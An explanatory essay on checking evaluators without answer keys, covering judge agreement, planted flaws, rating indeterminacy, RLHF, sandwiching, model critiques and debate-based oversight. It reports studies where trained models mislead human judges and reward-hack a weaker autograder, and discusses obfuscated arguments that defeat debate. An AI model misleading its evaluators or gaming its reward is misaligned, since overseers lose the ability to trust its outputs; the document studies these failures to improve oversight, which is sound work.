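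The combined score is 100 minus the percentage of words in errors, plus the percentage of words in rewards. GemTrans, a system from the middle of the official ranking, had errors in 9.6% of its words and rewards in 5.7%, for a score of 96.1. Its percentage of words in rewards was the highest of the nine translations in the sample, ahead of the human translation at about 4.2%. Several of the top systems had around 1% or less. The human translation came third by the combined score, compared with sixth in the official results, although some of that change is due to the errors being marked afresh.

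One person's marks on 40 documents cannot establish a method, and another annotator might disagree about what is "completely natural". Adding rewards to errors also lets a well-chosen idiom offset a mistranslation, which may be fair for a novel but would not be acceptable to a patient reading a leaflet. But an error count alone gives the same perfect score to all 15 passages in which the annotator found no errors, although 11 of them contained a reward and four did not.

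## Checking the judges when there is no answer key

A useful check on judges is one that a bad judge could fail. Studies of translation usually report how much the annotators agreed, but two bad judges can agree perfectly, so high agreement doesn't show that the annotators were right.

### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose two people compare pairs of translations and choose the better one in each. Each person is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both wrong 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so they agree on only 58% of the pairs. Two people choosing by coin toss would agree on 50%. But two English speakers with a little school French, who both pick whichever version looks more like the English, would agree every time, including when they are wrong.

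Two judges who were each right only 30% of the time would also agree on 58% of the pairs, because the sum is the same. But the agreement rate does limit what their average accuracy can be. When two judges disagree about a two-way choice with one right answer, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on 42% of the pairs, their average accuracy must therefore lie between 21% and 79%. Low agreement thus rules out both judges being excellent. If they never disagree, their average accuracy can be anything from 0 to 100%.

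In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a critique of autograders, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) link low reliability to random errors and low validity to systematic ones. Adding more judges averages out random errors but does not reduce a bias they share. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that research on autograders has focused much more on consistency than on validity.

Raw agreement also depends on how often the judges give each verdict. Suppose two editors decide separately whether each of 100 translations is fit to print:

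| | Second editor accepts | Second editor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First editor accepts | 82 | 8 |
| First editor rejects | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 translations, which sounds good. But each editor accepts 90% of the translations. If they had handed out those verdicts at random, they would both have accepted 81% and both rejected 1%, and so agreed on 82%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

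*κ* = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, so these editors agree only slightly more than they would by chance. If each had accepted half the translations and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would be 0.68. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared bias, so the two English speakers with school French would get a kappa of 1.

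Agreement is especially hard to reach on long outputs. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, paid five experts to read AI systems' reports on research questions in sets of three and award gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes. The experts agreed with each other 55.0% of the time, and an autograder agreed with them 51.6% of the time. The second figure doesn't show that the autograder failed, because the experts had no settled verdict for it to match. Averaging over many reports raised the correlation between the autograder's scores and the experts' preferences from 0.25 for single reports to at least 0.40 for whole systems. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend using human preferences to check rankings of systems, and asking experts about each criterion separately to check whether the autograder measures that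 criterion properly.

### Planting a difference

A researcher without an answer key can sometimes make a small one. She takes a good output, makes a version she knows is worse, and checks which one the judge prefers. Yang and colleagues ran a test of this kind with legal answers at three levels of quality, although the better answers were also longer.

The software company Cognition uses planted answers to test its rubrics. Its FrontierCode tasks ask AI models to make changes to existing open-source projects, and the rubrics come from the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), each task's author pretends to be a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution. If that solution passes, the rubric is too lenient. The author then writes a valid solution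 that differs from the obvious one, and if it fails, the rubric is too rigid. Finally, the author writes four solutions meant to earn different scores between 0 and 100%, to see whether the rubric separates them. These checks are close to Sadler's two-part test for a list of criteria, applied before anyone uses the list.

Planted differences can also test judgements that no living person is well placed to make. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asks language models to answer questions as particular kinds of writers between 1831 and 1930 would have. One question is how central the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to Western education in India, as an Indian nationalist historian would have put it in 1922. The correct answer comes from that historian's book, which gives the credit to Indians and notes that they founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay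 wrote on the subject. One of the planted wrong answers comes from an 1882 report by the colonial government, which says that Macaulay's advocacy was decisive. Both answers are authentic prose from the period, so a judge who responds only to period style cannot tell which is right.

For simpler questions, Underwood and colleagues gave their autograder unlabelled pairs in which both answers were correct or one was known to be wrong. On average, its error rates were below 5%, both for passing wrong answers and for failing correct ones. But they used this pass-or-fail method only for questions where the autograder had generally done well. For harder questions, such as whether a certain remark could have appeared in a Quaker periodical in the 1860s, they placed each answer on a scale by comparing it with several others.

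They also had more than one authentic answer for 80 questions, so they could hold one back and score it as if a model had written it. This showed how much two good answers can differ. A judge who marks down every departure from the reference would fail this test. The same test would work for translation if the tester submitted a second professional's version as a machine's.

Planted differences test only for faults that somebody thought to insert. A judge may notice every wrong date and still miss a plausible argument that doesn't support its conclusion. Passing the test shows that a judge can detect faults like the planted ones, which may not be the faults that matter in real outputs. The planted version may also be shorter or clumsier than the original, so that a judge can pick it out without noticing the fault.

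### Waiting for the outcome

Some judgements are predictions about what will work, so they can be checked against what happens later. Research taste, the ability to tell which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, is a good example. Experienced researchers recognise it in each other but find it hard to define. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of it without defining a well-chosen experiment.

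They wrote eight research tasks in machine learning, on topics such as choosing training data for a language model. Each task has a numerical score on test data that the researcher never sees. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, but a second AI model, the same one every time, writes and runs all the code, so the tested model's own programming skill doesn't affect its score. The model under test has up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics chip.

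The researchers recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks under the same conditions, at least two to a task, and used the best human attempt at each as the baseline. A model's result is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert needed 20 hours to reach a score and the model needed 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results differed enormously from task to task. So the model very probably chose experiments more efficiently than the experts did on tasks like these, but how much more efficiently is uncertain.

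The restriction to tasks like these is serious. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose work that is easy to check, typically taking under ten minutes to score, and they gave every researcher the problem to solve. TasteVal therefore leaves out picking a problem worth solving, which is a large part of research taste.

In a further experiment, closer to judging without an answer key, they hid the scoring method and all the scores for four of the tasks and told the models only that a score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the human experts could see their own scores.

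Both models made their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often built them from public data chosen to resemble what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and its scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

Outcomes are also partly luck. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each, changing only the random numbers used in training. They estimated from the variation that even someone who knew each experiment's true average score would mispredict a single result by about a fifth of the usual change from one experiment to the next. The best human researchers measured the random variation at the start and later ignored any improvement smaller than it, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

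*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a way to find out how a rejected option would have turned out, by taking points in an AI agent's work where there were two ways to proceed and running both to completion. For example, clean code and hasty code may pass the same tests at first, but the clean code makes later changes easier. The right choice is the one that led to the better result, and a model's taste is the share of choices it gets right when it sees only what was known at the time. If each option is run only once, however, the better result may be due to luck. Running both options is also rarely practical for long projects, such as a five-year research programme.

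### Asking the person the work was for

Maintainers of open-source projects have to keep working with the code they accept. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared maintainers' decisions with automatic tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and said whether they would accept each one, without being told who or what had written it. After an adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency, they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests.

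The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the highest rate to expect, so a model with a 34% approval rate got an adjusted score of 50%. On this scale, the automatic tests gave scores about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers did.

The maintainers rejected nearly a third of the code that a project had already accepted, but their other ratings suggest a narrower disagreement rather than poor judgement. They thought the human changes were on average 90% of the way to being acceptable, and they put about 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. They mostly recognised that the changes were good but differed over how good a change had to be. In the terms used earlier, they disagreed more about the standard than about the criteria.

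The decisions were also hypothetical, and the agents, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work after a rejection. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is an attempt to get maintainers' judgements without asking them about every new piece of code. More than 20 developers each spent over 40 hours per task writing criteria for what they would accept. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. At the launch in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%.

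One task in the first version shows what such criteria can add to tests. The model had to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in the program. For a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The user sees the same message, but if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, for example, only the first line will go there. The solution failed because the maintainer had made it an essential criterion that the whole warning go through the function.

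However, FrontierCode's score measures whether the code meets criteria that a maintainer wrote in advance, and language models apply some of those criteria. The score can therefore go wrong in all the ways that rubrics can. The most direct test would be to show maintainers a sample of finished solutions, without their scores, and ask which they would accept.

People can accept work that has faults. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the model solution differs from the change that the project had accepted. Cognition reports that when it reviewed the accepted code, it often found cases the programmers had overlooked, and in one project an AI agent found a security vulnerability. The person the work was for can say whether it meets her needs as she understands them, but her approval doesn't rule out faults she can't see. For example, a patient's satisfaction with a medical leaflet doesn't show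 that the dosage in it is right.

### Methods that fail in different ways

Each of these checks has a different weakness, so agreement between several of them is stronger evidence than agreement between several similar judges. In METR's study, for example, the automatic tests don't catch code that works but is badly written, while maintainers can be inconsistent or fussy. METR had maintainers review some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they found a valid change for only one problem. But they often rejected changes that had passed the tests. A failed test is therefore much stronger evidence against a change than a passed test is for it.

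*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on 92 pairs of research project proposals, in each of which experienced AI safety researchers preferred one proposal. It could take years to find out which projects would have succeeded, so models are scored by how often they choose the proposal the researchers preferred. Another experienced researcher would choose it an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for Claude Fable 5 and 50% for guessing.

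The best models beat experts at choosing experiments when scored against outcomes, but a leading model does worse than experts at choosing proposals when scored against other experts' choices. One possible explanation is that models are better at TasteVal's tasks, which have quick and clear results, than at judging a whole project from a description. Another is that the safety researchers share preferences that have little to do with a project's eventual value, so a model with better judgement could get a lower score. Nobody can tell these explanations apart without seeing how some of the projects turn out.

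Methods can also agree because they share a hidden weakness. Chehbouni and colleagues note that researchers have mostly justified autograders by showing that their scores correlate with people's. This is convincing only if the people's scores are sound. Annotators for SummEval, a popular collection of rated summaries, looked at five summaries at once and rated the fluency of each from 1 to 5, with fluency defined as the quality of the individual sentences. Later studies tested autograders against these ratings but used other scales, other definitions or no definition. One described the opposite of fluency as "disfluency", a disorder of speech. If an autograder's scores still correlate with the annotators' scores, both may reflect a general impression of the summary, so the correlation doesn't show that either measures fluency.

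### When more than one verdict is right

Two judges can disagree because somebody has made a mistake, which is what the checks so far assume, or because the question has more than one reasonable answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when researchers ignore the second cause.

**Rating indeterminacy** means that a single rater could reasonably give the same output more than one rating. Someone labeling an online comment as toxic or not may find it insulting if a stranger wrote it and harmless if a friend did. The comment lacks context, and the instructions may not say how rude a remark must be to count as toxic. This differs from disagreement between raters, because one person can see reasons for both labels.

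Most studies make the rater choose one label even when more than one seems reasonable, which loses information. Suppose half the raters label a comment toxic and half label it not toxic. The raters may be split into two camps, each sure of its answer, or every rater may think both labels are reasonable and pick one at random. Both cases produce the same recorded labels, so collecting more data of the same type won't distinguish them.

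The loss can lead researchers to choose the wrong autograder. Imagine two autograders that each label 100 comments. Sixty are clear. The other 40 could reasonably be labeled toxic or non-toxic, and people who have to choose tend to label them non-toxic. Autograder A labels the clear comments correctly and identifies the doubtful ones, but labels those toxic as a precaution. Autograder B labels the doubtful ones the way people do, but gets 20 of the clear ones wrong.

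| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear comments labelled correctly | 60 of 60 | 40 of 60 |
| Doubtful comments labelled as people label them | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Agreement when everyone must choose one label | 60% | 80% |
| Agreement when everyone may give both labels | 100% | 80% |

The usual test favours B, even though B makes real mistakes and A only treats doubtful cases differently. Guerdan and colleagues found a similar problem with real data. They tested eight language models on toxic comments, and the model that agreed best with people when both could give several labels came second from last when both had to choose one. The model that came first under forced choice was 30% less consistent with people's decisions than the one that came second from last. In the published version, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, they report that the usual method picked autograders that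 were up to 31% worse.

They propose asking both people and autograders to mark every label that could reasonably apply. If 50 of 100 raters mark only "toxic", 20 mark only "not toxic" and 30 mark both, then 80% consider "toxic" reasonable and 50% consider "not toxic" reasonable. Researchers can compare these two figures with the autograder's. Whoever uses the labels can then decide how to handle doubtful cases. A children's website might remove any comment that is toxic on some reasonable reading, while a political forum might remove only comments that are toxic on every reasonable reading. A simpler remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

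The method works for a fixed set of labels, including "win", "tie" and "lose" in comparisons, but not for scores on a continuous scale. It also relies on raters to recognise which readings are reasonable. An English speaker with school French might wrongly accept the word-for-word translation of the tweet as reasonable.

One way to separate errors from defensible readings is to tell the judges what they may have missed and ask them again. If an editor changes her verdict after a colleague points out a mistranslation, her first verdict was an error. If two editors know the same facts and still prefer different translations, both preferences may be defensible.

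The safety researchers in TASTE went through a step like this, discussing their disagreements before revising their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only the judgements that the researchers felt strongly about. Together these steps raised agreement with researchers outside the group from 53%, hardly better than chance, to 68%. Some of the original disagreement was probably error, because a less confident person who merely gave way to a colleague would not usually move closer to researchers who were not in the room. The remaining pairs are also easier, so a high score on them doesn't show how a judge would do on the proposals that divided the experts.

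### Position and tone

One of the easier biases to find is position bias, where an autograder comparing two answers may favour whichever it reads first. Position has nothing to do with quality, so any effect it has is an error, and a researcher can measure it by showing every pair in both orders. Suppose an autograder judges 100 pairs this way. It picks the same answer both times for 70 pairs, the answer shown first both times for 24, and the answer shown second both times for 6. If the 30 reversals were random, they should divide about equally, so a split of 24 to 6 points to a bias towards the first position. Counting each reversal as a tie removes most of the bias's effect, but the other 70 verdicts could still be wrong, because an autograder that always chose the longer answer would never reverse its verdict.

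A confident tone is harder to correct for than the order of the answers, because it remains when the order is swapped. People can be swayed by such surface qualities, though perhaps less than critics suppose. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, analysed why human raters preferred one AI response to another, and separated wins due to effectiveness from wins due to length or flattery. Effectiveness outweighed length and flattery by about 2.5 to 1. The same person also tended to weigh things in the same way across unrelated comparisons, while age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judged. Prolific sells access to human raters, so it has an interest in finding that they judge well. The 2.5 to 1 result also concerns length and flattery, which are not the same as confidence.

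A researcher could isolate the effect of tone by writing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, each in a confident and a hesitant style. Suppose judges choose the correct answer 80% of the time when it sounds confident and the incorrect one sounds hesitant, and 60% when the styles are swapped. The arithmetic that separated length from quality in the lawyers' judgements then shows that being correct adds 20 percentage points to an answer's chance of being chosen and sounding confident adds 10.

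Some of those 10 points may not be a mistake. If a colleague sounds sure only when she has checked her facts, people are right to trust her tone. The same habit misleads them when they read a language model that sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong. Whether a preference for confident answers is a bias therefore depends on who is answering, and a judge can't tell whether an answerer's confidence is reliable unless she can find out which answers were correct.

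## Judging work that is beyond the judge

Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips without writing down what a backflip is (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). They watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could repeatedly flip and land upright. The researchers wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it.

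### How a reward model learns from choices

A robot needs far more attempts than anyone could watch. The researchers therefore trained a second program, a **reward model**, to predict people's choices. The training runs in a loop:

1. The robot moves, at random to begin with, and the software records short clips.
2. A person compares two clips. She picks one, calls them equal, or says that she can't compare them, in which case the software ignores the pair.
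3. The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number and adds the numbers up. Training adjusts the model so that the clips people preferred tend to have higher totals.
4. The robot's controller learns to move in ways that earn high totals, which produces new clips to compare.

Step 3 uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with the clips' totals as their strengths. With totals of 2 and 1, it gives clip 1 a 73% chance. The penalty for each recorded choice is −ln of the probability the model assigned to it. If she picked clip 1, the penalty is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and if she picked clip 2, −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Training minimizes the sum of these penalties. Because people make mistakes, the researchers also assumed that one choice in ten is random, which lowers the 73% to 71%.

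People had to keep judging the program's behavior while it learned. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training on the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on forever. The early clips had not trained the reward model to penalize this.

The researchers chose comparisons because people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. But in the game Q*bert, the program never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because a clip of a second or two is hard to make sense of. Two seconds is long enough to judge a backflip but too short to judge the quality of a research plan.

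### When checking is easier than doing

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states the assumption behind this approach, which is that for many tasks people can evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce the behaviour that leads to it. For example, anyone who knows the rules of Go can see who won a game without knowing which move decided it. The Go program AlphaGo turned one game in its favour with a move that no human would have recommended.

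Some puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding a seating plan for a hundred guests, many of whom refuse to share a table, may take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished plan against the list of refusals. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) uses a standard problem of this type as its clear case, since an AI system can prove that a solution exists by supplying one. A system that reports that no solution exists has no comparably short proof to offer.

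Leike and colleagues note that yes-or-no questions are an exception to the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Anyone can say "yes" when asked whether a drug is safe, but checking that answer means finding out whether the drug is safe. They think the assumption holds again if the judge also asks for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to check than to produce. That seems right for a proof in small steps, but doubtful for a well-written essay on drug safety, where the judge has to notice which trials the essay leaves out.

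Computer code falls in between. Tests catch many faults, but Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) remark in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that anyone who has reviewed code knows how hard it is to find bugs by reading it.

The assumption holds best when the judge can see everything that matters in the output itself, or soon after using it. It is weakest when quality depends on evidence the output leaves out or on events that are years away. Even where it holds, the judge may not be able to do the easier task. For example, a layperson can't check an advanced proof, even though checking it is easier than discovering it.

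### Wrong answers that win approval

Developers train language models in much the same way, with people comparing answers instead of clips. They call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If the judges can't tell a right answer from one that only looks right, the training rewards both.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then judged the models' answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers from the trained models, although those answers were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 points for the stories and 18 for the programs.

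A later check of the experiment's code casts doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software cut the stories so short during training that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The language model could therefore learn to be persuasive but had little chance of learning to be right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three set-ups with a newer model, full stories and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human judgements, and they agree that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

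People did accept those wrong answers, so that part of the result holds. But the study is poor evidence about ordinary training, where developers try to give a model the information it needs. It may be more relevant to work that is beyond the judge, where the reward also comes from someone who can't see what makes an answer right.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar pattern without withholding anything, though their judge was an autograder. "Reward hacking" means earning a high score without doing the task, and RLAIF is RLHF with feedback from an AI system. They trained a language model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it when the autograder, a weaker model, accepted its solution. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the autograder became steadily worse at telling right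 solutions from wrong ones.

This can happen even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on approval concentrates a model's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious mistakes and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 50 in total. If training removes exactly the mistakes they caught, 5 obvious and 45 subtle ones remain. The model now makes half as many mistakes, but reviewers with the same skill would catch only 9 of the remaining 50, or 18%, compared with 50% before.

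### Sandwiching

Researchers have proposed several ways to help a judge with work she can't assess alone. Testing these methods requires tasks where somebody knows the right answer but the judge doesn't. **Sandwiching** sets up such tests by using an AI system that, as *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) explains, is more capable than laypeople but less capable than experts. The laypeople judge with the system's help, and their verdicts are then compared with the experts'.

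The English speaker with a little school French could take part in such a test. She would compare the two French versions of the tweet with help from a language model, and might learn from it that *rien de tel que* is used to recommend things. Researchers would then check whether she had come to prefer the version that bilingual readers prefer.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested the idea on exam-style questions and on questions about long passages under a time limit. People who could chat with an often unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than people without it. The result was encouraging because the researchers regarded chat as a trivial starting point.

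### Critiques written by a model

One simple aid is a list of possible faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), a language model wrote critiques of answers, and people used them while also looking for faults themselves. They found something to criticise in 78% of cases with the critiques and 54% without them, in about the same time. Their average rating of the answers fell from 5.6 to 4.9. Most of the additional faults were minor, though people also found more serious ones.

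A longer list of faults doesn't prove that the ratings improved. Models sometimes invent problems, so the judge still has to decide whether each alleged fault is real and how much it matters. She may also stop looking for faults that the critic didn't mention.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps an autograder. One model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and defended its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the verdicts in three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

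The critic helped when it was better than the autograder at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the autograder checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the autograder. The autograder also checked the solution much less often once it had a critique to read, and tended to summarise the critic's claims rather than test them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the three successes also involved the most capable models. The first critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

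### Splitting the task into parts

A judge who can't assess a whole report may be able to assess its parts. Leike and colleagues proposed **recursive reward modelling**, in which people train AI assistants on tasks they can evaluate and then use those assistants to evaluate harder work. A reviewer of a report on a new drug might have one assistant check the statistics and another compare each quotation with its source. With their help, she could judge the work of a more capable system, and that system could then become the next assistant.

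Researchers have also trained models to score each step of an answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics and code. A step in a calculation often has a checkable answer, but a step in open-ended work may not.

Splitting a task can leave the hard judgement in one of the parts. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of using an experiment on a specially built test model to help judge whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts may disagree about how relevant the experiment is even if they agree on every detail of it. Splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but whether this is true of safety research is an open question.

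Someone also has to put the parts back together. Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that a system is safe, and each has a one in ten chance of being badly wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If each paper's chance of error comes entirely from the same shared assumption, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten. A judge could assess every paper correctly and still be wildly overconfident about the conclusion by treating their errors as independent.

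### Debate between two models

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides which is right. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how this could work for a large change to a computer program. One system writes the change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The writer traces through the function to defend it, and the reviewer disputes a single step, which relies on a software library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system uses a different version of the library. The human judge can now look up which version is installed without having to understand the rest of the change.

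This requires much less of the judge than reading the code would. She still has to answer the last small question correctly, and the debaters have to find a small question whose answer settles the large one.

In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge who can only do quick checks can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that a theory of oversight should focus on learning, though it accepts that it is tempting to conclude from this result that people could supervise models on all such problems.

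### When nobody can find the flaw

Debaters with limited computing power face an additional problem. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Her opponent, Bob, can run a quick test that shows she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them.

Alice divides the possible factors, up to the square root of the number, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of her ten claims is false. Under the usual rules Bob must identify the false claim, but neither he nor Alice can. If he guesses a range, she divides it into ten more. Bob knows that her argument has a flaw but can't show the judge where it is. Researchers call this the **obfuscated arguments problem** and have seen it in practice.

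Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what Bob has to do. In their **prover-estimator debate**, Alice breaks her answer into smaller claims and Bob gives the probability that each is true. Alice picks a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They then debate that claim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge. If Alice says that a probability is too low, her reward is:

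reward = truth − Bob's probability

Here truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If she says "too high", the reward has the opposite sign.

If the factor is equally likely to be in any of the ten ranges, Bob can give each of Alice's claims a probability of 90% while giving no chance to all ten being true. Suppose Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1, and once in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average reward is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she can't profit without knowing where the factor is. (The full rules also reward Alice for showing that Bob's probabilities are inconsistent from one round to the next.) The researchers prove that Bob can find suitable probabilities with computing effort comparable to Alice's.

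This protection makes it harder for an honest Alice to win, because Bob can cast doubt on true claims too. The proof that she can win requires her argument to be **stable**, which means that small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. If each part has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most *ρ* × *ε*, where *ρ* is a fairly small number.

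For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives a *ρ* of 4. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of disappearing, however the errors are related. An argument with ten steps that must all be true has a *ρ* of 10, and a longer argument of this kind is less stable.

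If Alice's argument is too unstable, she may lose even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is the safer mistake, because people's judgements are imprecise and an argument that depends on a delicate combination of them deserves suspicion. That is reasonable, but some good philosophical arguments are long chains in which every step is needed.

The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

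### What happens when people judge debates

In 2022, short debates did not make people more accurate on questions about long passages. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 were more encouraging when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. These experiments compared debate with **consultancy**, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were less accurate with an adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and many of their errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Someone deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in a similar position.

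Debate helped less when the judge could also see the text. Elasky and colleagues take this to suggest that some of the benefit came from debaters quoting useful passages rather than from helping the judge assess an argument. The distinction matters for work beyond the judge, because a layperson with an advanced proof already has every line and needs help assessing the argument.

Later experiments recorded what people believed before the debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges gave a verdict on a disputed factual claim before and after questioning two AI debaters over three rounds. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technical topics. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false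 belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The table shows how often people picked the true one of two statements.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate made people's answers more accurate, but a single adviser did not. People who read a debate were still wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The debate group's first answers were also much less accurate than the adviser group's. Some of that gap may have been chance, in which case part of the improvement would have happened without the debate.

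The judges' confidence was some guide to their accuracy. Those who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they gave only 28% of the verdicts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, a study with 369 judges, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that the way one side presented its case moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

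Autograders gained less than people did from reading the debates. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also had groups of autograders discuss their verdicts. When every member was a copy of the same model, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. In groups of different models, those in the minority gave up wrong answers more often.

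### Using debate in training

In those experiments, nobody trained the debaters on the judges' verdicts. Kenton and colleagues did so in their mathematics experiment, where they added a critic to the training that had gone wrong. One copy of the model in training, called Alice, wrote a solution, and another copy, called Bob, argued against it. The weaker autograder then decided whether the solution was correct. Bob's reward was 1 minus Alice's.

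At its best, the model trained with the autograder alone solved 72.6% of new problems. Adding debate raised this to 74.7%, about 45% of the way to the 77.3% reached with an answer key in place of the autograder. Debate also kept accuracy near its peak, which is more useful because a developer without an answer key can't see accuracy starting to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The researchers had to limit the length of Bob's critiques to get this result. Without a limit, his critiques grew long and he won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it also leaves little room to explain a subtle error. With an even weaker autograder, letting Alice reply to Bob helped.

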